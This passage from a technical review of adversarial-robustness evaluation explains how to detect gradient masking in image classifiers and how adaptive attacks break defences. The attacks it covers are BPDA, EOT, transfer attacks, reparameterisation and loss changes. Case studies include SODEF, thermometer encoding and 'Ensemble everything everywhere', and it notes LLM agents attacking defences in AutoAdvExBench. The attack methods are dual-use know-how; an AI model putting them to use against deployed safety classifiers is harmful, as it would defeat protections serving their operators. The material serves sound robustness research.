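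Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop lowering the model's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack succeeds no more often. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), which proposes smooth activation functions for adversarially trained networks, reports this check for an ImageNet ResNet-50. Accuracy was 48.7% after 5 steps of PGD, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200.

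A curve that levels off shows that the attack has stopped making progress, either because it has found the worst allowed picture or because it is stuck. On the rounding layer, the curve for PGD started at x = 0 is flat from the first step. In Huang and colleagues' table, the network with ODE blocks throughout clearly fails the check, because its accuracy falls by 37 points between 20 and 1,000 steps. The network with a single ODE block loses only 7 points, but CW breaks it on every picture.

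### Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows

Allowing larger changes can only help the attacker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack is faulty. *Smooth Adversarial Training* reports that its network's accuracy under attack fell by more than 25% when ε rose from 4 to 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), and that the attack succeeded completely at 16.

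This check catches attacks that can't move at all, but it gives little evidence of how well an attack works at the ε the researchers care about. Suppose PGD attacks the rounding layer from twenty random starting points. At ε = 1, at least one of them lands beyond the breaking point more than 99.9% of the time, so the model passes. At ε = 0.4, the same attack still misses 28% of the time.

### The loss surface should look smooth

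Researchers often plot the loss around a test image along two directions, usually one found by an attack and one chosen at random. A jagged surface suggests that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. A smooth surface is only weak evidence that the gradient is a good guide, because a CIFAR image can vary in 3,072 independent directions and the plots usually cover only a few images. The surface may also look smooth because it is flat near the original image, which leaves the attack little gradient to follow.

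### A clean pass

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give a good example of a model that passes these checks. They raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 60.07% by changing the training, mainly with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. They kept the architecture the same, so they had less reason than most to suspect masking, but they still ran the diagnostics.

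Rebuffi and colleagues' largest network, a WideResNet-70-16, had 62.65% accuracy after APGD on cross-entropy and 60.07% after targeted APGD. FAB and Square Attack did not lower it further. Accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy fell gradually as they raised ε to 64/255. At 8/255, it levelled off after 50 steps in a test that ran to 1,000. The loss surfaces around the first two test images were smooth, though the researchers admit that such plots are hard to interpret further.

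Even on this network, which showed no sign of masking, accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy levelled off 2.58 points above the final figure as steps increased. More steps would not have closed that gap, but a different loss did. A flat step curve under one loss is therefore not enough to establish a gain of one or two points.

### Masked models that pass

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examines defences that mask their gradients but generally pass the 2018 checks. One is Feature Scattering, a form of adversarial training that also uses strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class well below 1.

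To attack such models, they built a version of PGD guided by a second network that doesn't mask its gradients. Its loss rewards perturbations that make the attacked network's class scores resemble the second network's scores on the same perturbed image. The table compares this guided attack with ordinary PGD on Feature Scattering at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
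|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 1.1% |

On CIFAR-100, using ten times as many attack steps lowered accuracy by one point, while the guided attack lowered it by about another 41 points. Naseer and colleagues argue that label smoothing makes the loss surface smooth near the training data, which weakens the gradients there but leaves adversarial examples farther out within the allowed region. If they are right, a smooth loss plot around a test image would be a result of the masking.

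They tested this explanation on a ResNet-18 trained against a single-step attack with large random starts. Increasing only the label smoothing raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much smaller when they trained against a ten-step attack, so it is less of a concern for architectures tested with standard adversarial training. But if only the new architecture is trained with label smoothing, the effect of the smoothing could still be mistaken for an effect of the layer.

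Their own figures also show that whether Feature Scattering passes the black-box check depends on which gradient attack the researcher compares with Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack left 59.12% accuracy. That is lower than the 64.2% left by APGD on cross-entropy, which indicates masking, but higher than the 48.9% left by APGD on DLR, so the second comparison shows no sign of masking. The full AutoAttack ensemble exposed more of the model's weakness, and RobustBench lists its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 36.64%.

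### Why the base model is the best source for a transfer attack

A transfer attack doesn't use the new layer's gradients. The model's accuracy under the attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy whatever the source network, but the bound is usually tighter when the source resembles the target. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a source that is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to a baseline, they recommend trying the baseline as the source.

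The base model is also the right comparison for a claim about architecture. If the new layer only masks gradients, the modified network still makes roughly the same mistakes as the base model, so perturbations that fool one should fool the other. The modified network's transfer accuracy is its accuracy on perturbations computed on the base model. If this is lower than its accuracy under direct attack, the direct attack overestimates robustness by at least the difference. If it is also lower than the base model's own robust accuracy, the claimed gain disappears.

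SODEF, a stable neural ODE design from 2021, shows how much this check can reveal. It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces the last layer with a neural ODE block followed by one or more ordinary layers. The block's equation has stable equilibrium points, so slightly perturbed features should settle near the same point as the originals. On a network trained with TRADES, the reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with SODEF and 53.69% without it.

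The SODEF evaluation included a transfer check, which attacked the base model with AutoAttack and tested the resulting pictures on SODEF. Croce and colleagues found a flaw in this check. AutoAttack returns the original picture unchanged when the attack fails or the model already misclassifies the picture. Because the base model was robust, most of the transferred pictures were clean. AutoAttack also stops once it has fooled the base model, without trying to make the wrong prediction more confident, so the perturbations it does return may not transfer well.

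Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of APGD on every image, with three losses, and transferred the high-loss results whether or not they fooled the base model. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack outputs but 52.2% on the transferred APGD examples. The base model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9%, so the block apparently made it slightly less robust.

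RobustBench records the same reversal for a much stronger base model.

| Base model | Base model alone | SODEF under AutoAttack | SODEF with transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES network | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with CutMix and extra data | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The second base model is the network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with CutMix and extra images, which has 92.23% accuracy on clean images. Under AutoAttack, SODEF appeared to gain 4.7 points over this base. RobustBench marks SODEF's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, and transferred examples show that AutoAttack overestimated SODEF's robust accuracy by at least 7.08 points. That puts SODEF 2.36 points below the base model. The base model's figure could also be slightly too high, but MALT's results on ordinary adversarially trained networks suggest an error of less than 0.1 points.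 The SODEF block did raise accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

Later evaluations have adopted the corrected method. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), for example, runs six attacks on the base model and tests the resulting images on the defended one. Its APGD attacks always return a perturbed image, either one that fools the base model or the one with the highest loss.

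### When transfer attacks fail

Transfer attacks work well on SODEF because it keeps most of the base model's weights, but they can still fail on other defences that do so. AID-purifier, another of the nine defences, alters each picture to make it look less like an adversarial example, then passes it to an unchanged classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone had 49.3% accuracy. With the purifier, accuracy was 56.0% on transferred perturbations but 43.8% under a direct attack with BPDA. A researcher who ran only the transfer test would have reported a 6.7-point gain, although the purifier lowered accuracy by 5.5 points under the direct attack.

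Uesato and colleagues explain that the defended model may have its own adversarial examples, different enough from the original model's that a transfer attack misses them. They describe an extreme case in which a transfer attack hardly changed a model's accuracy, even though its true robust accuracy was 0%.

The problem is likely to be worse for new activation functions and stems, because researchers usually retrain the whole network, and separately trained networks share fewer mistakes. A transfer attack as weak as the one in the *Defensive Quantization* experiment could fail to reveal that a modified network's robustness is greatly overestimated. A useful control is to train a second copy of the base model and attack it with the same perturbations. If the perturbations work much better on the copy than on the modified network, the new layer has changed which perturbations succeed, but not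 necessarily how many successful ones exist.

### An argument from a failed transfer attack

*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) treats the weak effect of a transfer attack as evidence of sound gradients. The paper studies EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking units that draws labelled boxes around objects in an image. The attack was designed to lower the total confidence of all the boxes. At ε = 8/255, ten-step PGD reduced mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042, but removed only 29% of the boxes. A 100-step APGD attack removed 89% of the boxes but left the score slightly higher than PGD did, at 0.056.

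Kang and Baek acknowledge that a stronger attack doing less damage resembles gradient masking. They reject that explanation for three reasons, some more convincing than others.

The number of boxes removed rose steadily with the number of steps. This is good evidence that the gradient carries information, because the attack optimizes for removing boxes. Once most of the boxes are wrong, removing them need not lower the accuracy score further, so the odd result may come from the choice of loss. But the steady rise also means the ten-step attack was far from finished.

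A further test used a loss that disturbs the membrane potentials, the internal charges that build up in spiking units until they fire. This loss increased the drop in accuracy on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4% and made almost no difference on three other spiking detectors. The results again show that the gradient is of some use to the attack. However, a partly masked gradient could give the same results, and the improvement on EMS-YOLO means that the standard loss had not produced the worst case.

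The transfer argument is the weakest. Kang and Baek reason that transfer attacks beat white-box attacks when gradients are obfuscated, and that theirs did not. That would pass the check, but the other detectors may have been too different from EMS-YOLO for perturbations to carry over. Their measure of the transfer attacks is also hard to interpret. They call the attacks "inert" based on an index that subtracts the percentage of boxes removed from the percentage of accuracy lost. This index is near zero both when an attack does nothing and when it destroys everything. YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional detector, scored −3.7 under white-box PGD while losing 99.6% of its boxes.

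Kang and Baek leave query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack ensemble to future work. These tests matter because the study's white-box attacks on EMS-YOLO all relied on a surrogate gradient, and Schmolli and colleagues found that a poorly chosen surrogate can hide most of a spiking network's weakness. A query-based attack needs no surrogate because it compares the detector's outputs directly.

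Masking could not be hiding much further loss of accuracy here, since the score is already close to zero. But it could affect the paper's main claim, that this detector fails in an unusual way by keeping its boxes and getting them wrong. If a query-based attack with the same loss removed nearly all the boxes, as PGD does on conventional detectors, the unusual failure would look more like a product of the gradient attacks than a property of the detector.

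## How is an attack adapted to a layer that hides its gradients?

The checks in the last section can show that an attack has missed adversarial examples, but they often don't find those examples. To find them, the attacker usually has to change the attack to suit the layer. An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, using everything known about the defence and staying within the threat model.

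The attacker may compute perturbations by any method, even on a network that differs from the real one, because only the real network's prediction determines whether the attack succeeds. A poor method can waste the attacker's time but can't make the model look less robust than it is.

The right method depends on what is wrong with the gradient.

| Fault | Method | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
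| One layer's gradient is zero, undefined or misleading | BPDA | That layer's slope, in the backward pass only |
| The gradient varies randomly between runs | EOT | The number of gradients averaged at each step |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes in a repeated computation | Reparameterisation | The variable that the attack searches over |
| The layer's output jumps, or depends on only a few of its inputs | Replacement and transfer | The whole layer, in both passes |
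| The loss is flat, or is a poor measure of success | A new loss | The quantity that the attack maximises |

### BPDA: a substitute slope

Suppose the suspect layer q takes an input u and returns v = q(u). Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works out the gradient at the layer's input from the gradient at its output:

∂L/∂u = (∂q/∂u)ᵀ · ∂L/∂v

If q is a hard threshold, ∂q/∂u is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient reaches the earlier layers or the picture. BPDA, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, changes that one factor:

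∂L/∂u ≈ (∂g/∂u)ᵀ · ∂L/∂v, with ∂L/∂v still computed at the real output v = q(u)

Here g is a differentiable function that resembles q. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Run the real network forwards, including q.
2. Compute gradients backwards, using g's slope at the suspect layer and the true slope everywhere else.
3. Take a PGD step and repeat, usually for more steps than normal, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

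If the layer's output is close to its input, as with an image filter, g can be the identity. The identity has slope 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, is a full-sized example of a hard threshold. With ten levels, it turns each pixel value x into ten binary digits, and digit k is 1 if x is above k/10. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The 2018 paper attacked it with the substitute

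g(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/10, 0 ), 1 )

which is flat below the threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. At 0.66, the pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients at the first six digits. This is a crude approximation. Raising the pixel to 0.71 would flip the seventh digit, but the substitute has zero slope there.

BPDA's differentiable approximation was good enough to attack thermometer encoding. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, an encoded network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under BPDA. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, kept 47%, so an apparent gain of 33 points became a loss of 17, probably because the encoded network had trained against a weak attack.

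The strength of the attack depends on the choice of g. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried several substitutes in the same 50-step attack. A thermometer-encoded network kept 18.5% accuracy when g was the identity, but only 3.7% when g was a small two-layer network trained to imitate the encoding. The identity worked better against a network that compresses its input as a JPEG, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the two-layer network. They suggest that the thermometer encoding needs a nonlinear substitute, while on JPEG the trained substitutes can overfit their limited data.

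Spiking networks add a further choice, the sharpness of the substitute. A common slope for their threshold is

g′(u) = α / ( 2 [ 1 + (παu/2)² ] )

where u is the distance between a unit's internal charge and its threshold. A large α resembles the true step more closely, but the slope almost vanishes for units far from the threshold. At u = 1, it is 0.092 for α = 2 and 0.010 for α = 20.

No single α suits every unit, so in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set α separately for each unit and image as the attack runs, making it inversely proportional to the unit's average distance from its threshold. At a setting they use for illustration, a unit typically 1 away gets an α of about 3, and one typically 0.1 away gets about 31. Adapting α this way made attacks substantially more successful across several training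 methods and architectures, and they conclude that earlier work had significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. Even with the better gradients, PGD and APGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so the researchers also designed a new rule for the step size.

### EOT: averaging over the randomness

If a network makes random choices r each time it runs, the attacker wants to raise its average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

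∇ₓ E[ L(fᵣ(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(fᵣ(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f_{rᵢ}(x), y)

where the sum runs over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ. At each PGD step, the attacker runs the network n times, averages the n gradients and moves in the resulting direction. The next step uses new draws.

New random draws help keep the attack from overfitting to a fixed set of transformations. One ImageNet defence from 2018 resized and padded each image at random. Its designers tested it with an attack that overfitted to a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered attacking larger sets computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an image counted as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten trials.

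EOT often has to be combined with another method. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers attacked it using BPDA for the reconstruction, but did not use EOT to average over the random choice of pixels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used both methods and reduced ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15% at ε = 8/255.

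They also tested Mixup Inference, which blends each test image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 57%, compared with 42.5% for its base model. EOT lowered the 57% to 43.9%, which cut the gain over the base model from 14.5 points to 1.4. Any remaining weakness in the attack could account for those 1.4 points.

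Averaging can also help when a deterministic layer makes the loss jagged. The attacker can average gradients over many points close to the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the k-WTA activation function.

### Replacing the layer and transferring the result

BPDA keeps the real layer in the forward pass. The attacker can instead replace it in both passes:

1. Copy the network with all its weights, but delete the suspect layer or swap in a smooth one.
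2. Attack the copy with ordinary gradients.
3. Run the resulting images through the real network and count the errors.

This is a transfer attack, but its source model shares nearly everything with the target. Tramèr and colleagues consider transfer attacks weak in general but accept that they can be strong in this case.

The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote among three networks that use different numerical precision. Small shifts in the networks' probabilities usually don't change the vote, so it gives an attack little gradient to follow. The attack that broke EMPIR averaged the three sets of probabilities instead, and 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

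Sometimes the attacker can delete an operation without changing the function. Another of the defences, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, ended by computing log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. But in 32-bit arithmetic, exp(y) overflows once y passes about 89, which breaks the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed this and similar operations, targeted several wrong classes in turn, and reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to 5%.

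Researchers disagree about when to use full replacement or BPDA. The 2018 paper found full replacement many times less effective than BPDA on thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. This may be because the real classifier receives the moved image, while a copy without the generative model receives the original. But Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as a last resort, because every extra component in an attack is another place for errors. BPDA can also work poorly if the layer's output jumps, since each gradient describes only one side of the jump and the next step may land on the other. Researchers can run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

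Reparameterisation is a way to attack defences that run an optimisation loop on each image. If the loop is p and the classifier is f, the prediction is f(p(x)). The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop does not change, so that p(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z instead of x. The prediction becomes f(h(z)), so the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop. For Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, the generator can serve as h. In theory, this reduces accuracy to 0%. In practice, the loop was imperfect and changed even the generator's own images, so the 2018 paper used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

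### Changing the loss

Even with good gradients, an attack can fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. DLR solves the problem of overconfident predictions, but some layers need a loss designed for them. One defence in the 2020 study gives each class a fixed target vector and predicts the class whose vector is closest to the network's output. Cross-entropy was a poor loss for attacking this network, but when Tramèr and colleagues used the distance to the target vectors instead, accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

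They also recommend that a loss be "consistent", meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Another defence had a detector for each class and rejected an image if the predicted class's detector flagged it as adversarial. Its designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, although only the predicted class's detector mattered. Targeting one class and its detector at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

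### The 2018 and 2020 case studies

These methods became standard through two large re-evaluations. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that had been presented with claims of white-box robustness, but no proof, at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The two that survived were forms of adversarial training.

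By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all with existing techniques, usually reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

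### Automating part of the work

A year later, Yao and colleagues automated part of it. Their tool, A³, designs an attack by searching over the kinds of choices human attackers make: which layers to remove or give a BPDA substitute, which attack algorithm and settings to use, and which loss to maximise.

The tool first chooses a version of the network to attack. It runs APGD on cross-entropy with a BPDA substitute in each possible position, then with each removable layer removed, and keeps the version that gives the strongest attack. Next it tries 64 attacks, each a combination of algorithm, settings and loss, on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It then searches for another attack to use on the images that survived, up to a total of three attacks.

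A³ was compared with AutoAttack on 24 models, with BPDA added to AutoAttack where a layer had no usable gradient. On ten models, A³ found adversarial examples for a further 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. On the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. Five of those 14 were leading adversarially trained networks with no special component, and on these the two tools' results differed by at most 0.08 percentage points. This agrees with the evidence from MALT that AutoAttack misses little on ordinary networks.

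The measured robustness can depend on how much computing time the attack is allowed. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network at ε = 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and A³ left 63.56% with its usual time limit. With a much longer limit, A³ found an attack that left 17.70%, although that attack took 38 hours to run instead of 100 minutes. The first two results differ by less than 1.4 points, but both overestimate the network's robust accuracy by at least 45 points.

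A³ can combine only the techniques its designers gave it, whereas language models can in principle write new attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break 51 published implementations of defences. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy by more than half. The best agent in the first version of the study, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran 31 of the defences correctly and made 22 differentiable. It found a useful single-step attack on 13 and succeeded with PGD on 11.

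In one case, the agent bypassed a non-differentiable operation by writing its own gradient, but that gradient was just the sum of the pixel values, which gives no information about where adversarial examples lie. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, all the agents together broke 37% of these defences, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. They broke 87% of a set rewritten as clear teaching exercises, so untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. These results are for models from 2025, and current agents may do considerably better.

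### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024. The defence needs no adversarial training, and they reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It has three parts:

- **Noisy copies at several resolutions.** The defence shrinks the image to several sizes, adds noise, enlarges each copy to full size and adds more noise. The network receives all the copies together.
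- **Classifiers on intermediate layers.** A simple linear classifier on each of several layers produces its own score for every class.
- **CrossMax.** This rule combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for a class is its third-highest value.

A small example with four layers and two classes shows how CrossMax can hide gradients.

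| Layer | Cat score | Dog score | Dog score after both subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The third-highest value for "dog" is −2, from layer 1. The final score for "cat" is 0, so the prediction is "cat". An attacker who raises layer 3's dog score from 2 to 3 has made progress, but the final dog score stays at −2 and the gradient for that change is zero. If the rule took the mean of the original scores instead, the same change would raise the final dog score by 0.25.

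The defence looked credible because it kept high but plausible accuracy under AutoAttack and its gradients produced pictures that made sense to people. When an attack with unlimited perturbation started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", cat features appeared. This suggested that the attack could optimise through the defence, so masking seemed unlikely. Researchers had also seen such gradients in networks that really were robust.

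Neither argument holds at ε = 8/255. An attack with no limit on the perturbation can succeed by following a gradient that is right only on average and over long distances, but the success of a small perturbation depends on how the loss changes close to the image. Many robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people, but a network can have such gradients without being robust, as ME-Net did.

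For *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset. Their first version had a bug that let perturbations exceed ε, so the figures here come from the corrected 2025 version.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
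| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with mean aggregation, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Ordinary PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps average out some of the noise. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a mean. The copy with the mean was much easier to fool, either because CrossMax had been providing real robustness or because it had been masking gradients. If CrossMax had been providing real robustness, images that fooled the copy should mostly have failed against the real network. In the transfer test, those images fooled the real network far more often than the direct attack did, which indicated that CrossMax had been masking gradients.

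EOT then dealt with the random noise. The final tuning introduced no new ideas, but it used more steps, up to 100 draws for each gradient, and a loss based on the margin between raw class scores. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 16 points. A separate attack based on APGD lowered accuracy to 13.8%, and combining the best results of both attacks lowered it to 10.9%. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 points.

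With only 100 images, the standard error of the final figure is about 3 points. That is too large to judge a gain of one or two points, but small compared with an overestimate of 50 points.

Some newer architectures have not yet been tested this way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that its randomised classifier kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's rand version, about ten points below its accuracy on clean images. The paper also tests the classifier with Square Attack, PGD with increasing numbers of steps, and transfer attacks from a ResNet-50. None of these attacks replaces the part of the network that might be masking gradients, and the paper warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the classifier's accuracy.

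### A 2026 architecture that concedes obfuscated gradients

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final stage for networks that have already had adversarial training. This stage compares an image's features with one prototype per class and predicts the class with the nearest prototype. Each prototype blends a stored average over the training data with an average over the current batch. For the batch average, the network's original classifier first assigns each image to its highest-scoring class.

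This assignment is an argmax, which acts as a hard threshold, so a tiny change to an image can move it to another class and make the prototypes jump. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients and adds that a very sharp but differentiable version of the argmax would be just as hard to attack. An early design that used only the batch averages appeared robust only because its gradients were masked.

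The evaluation therefore runs APGD on the original classifier and on a soft version of the new stage that replaces the argmax with probabilities, then tests the resulting images on the real model. It also runs Square Attack on the real model. The reported figure is the lowest accuracy from any of these attacks. In 11 comparisons with the original networks, the new stage raised this accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 74.1% to 76.4%.

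This protocol is much better than AutoAttack alone. It includes the two most obvious replacements for the suspect layer and an attack that needs no gradients. But it isn't enough to establish gains of this size, for several reasons:

- **The comparison favours the new model.** The original networks face attacks that follow their own gradients. The new model faces only transferred images and Square Attack, both of which tend to be weaker. The protocol has no attack that runs the real forward pass and follows a BPDA gradient through it.
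- **The attacks are short.** To save computing time, Wang uses 40 APGD steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the CIFAR images. This raises the original networks' accuracy by about 0.5 points over their leaderboard scores. The effect on the new model could be larger, since attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" and on spiking networks needed hundreds of steps.
- **The lowest accuracy from any one attack is a loose bound.** Taken literally, it counts only the images broken by the single best attack. Counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does, can only lower the figure.
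- **Predictions depend on the batch.** Changing one image can move the prototypes used for the others. An attacker who optimised a whole batch together might exploit this.

The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is ten of the 2,500 test images. Even the larger gains could disappear if a direct attack broke a few more images per hundred. A convincing test would start from the transferred images and run BPDA on the real model for several hundred steps, optimising whole batches. It would count an image as broken if any attack succeeded on it.

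## Do smooth activation functions give real robustness?

Smooth activation functions are meant to improve gradients, unlike the layers in the last section, which hid them. Each step of adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to make the attack and then to update the weights. *Smooth Adversarial Training* argues that ReLU, the usual activation function, makes gradients less useful for both purposes, and that replacing it with a smooth function makes the network more robust without reducing accuracy or adding computation.

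ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The smooth alternatives bend gradually.

| Function | Formula | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Parametric softplus, α = 10 | (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | x / (1 + exp(−x)) | 0.45 | 0.55 |

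Suppose a unit's input is −0.05 and the attack's next step will raise it by 0.5. ReLU's output will rise from 0 to 0.45, but its slope at the starting point is zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient. Parametric softplus has a slope of 0.38 there. A single-step attack computes the gradient only once, so it can't correct the error. *Smooth Adversarial Training* used a single-step attack during training to save time.

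### Smoothing only the backward pass

The paper's most informative experiment trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with ReLU in the forward pass and the slope of parametric softplus in the backward pass. This amounts to using BPDA during training. The test attack was 200-step PGD at the same ε.

| Where training used the smooth slope | No attack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (base model) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
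| Making the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

At test time all four are ordinary ReLU networks, so there is no new layer that could hide gradients from the attack. Training might still have created some masking, but the design removes the most obvious cause. Two other remedies for the base model were less effective. Adding a second attack step during training raised its robustness by 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

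Accuracy under attack rose to 38.7% with parametric softplus in both passes. SiLU did best, with 42.3% under attack and 69.7% on clean images. Better gradients alone account for 3.9 points of SiLU's 9.3-point gain. The other 5.4 points came from networks that also had a different function at test time, so masking could still explain that part of the gain.

### Which network does the attack flatter?

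There is a good argument against masking here: better-behaved gradients should shrink the overestimate, so the measured gain would understate the true one.

Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee real robustness. The tanh function is smooth everywhere, yet its flat ends caused most of the masking in the *Defensive Quantization* experiment. SiLU, GELU and softplus approach a slope of 1 for large positive inputs, so they don't saturate on that side. That makes masking less likely, but this still needs testing.

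*Smooth Adversarial Training* includes a small test of whether ReLU's gradient weakens attacks. It attacks ReLU networks with single-step PGD, first using ReLU's own slope in the backward pass and then using softplus's. The smoother gradient lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% on a network without adversarial training, but only from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. ReLU's gradient therefore makes a weak attack less effective, but only slightly on adversarially trained networks, the kind that matters here.

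In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) provide a much better test. They also trained ImageNet ResNet-50s against a single-step attack at ε = 4/255, changed only the activation function, and tested both networks with increasingly strong attacks.

| Attack | ReLU | GELU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.31 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.79 |
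| PGD, 50 steps | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.81 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.10 |

The gain from GELU grew every time the attacks improved, but it should have shrunk if GELU had been masking gradients. Five-step PGD overestimated the ReLU network's robustness by at least 12.3 points and the GELU network's by at least 8.5. AutoAttack seems to miss very few adversarial examples on ordinary robust networks, so the nine-point difference between these two networks is almost certainly real.

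A weak attack can therefore hide the benefit of a smooth function. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose ReLU as the best. But it based that choice on a single-step attack, the kind most likely to overstate ReLU's robustness, so its ranking is weak evidence.

### How much depends on the ReLU baseline?

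Even if two networks really differ in robustness, ReLU may not limit robustness in general. Both ImageNet studies trained their ReLU baseline against only a single-step attack. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists a ReLU ResNet-50 that reaches 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack after standard adversarial training, which uses a multi-step attack. That is 8.55 points above Bai and colleagues' ReLU network and only 0.55 points below their GELU network.

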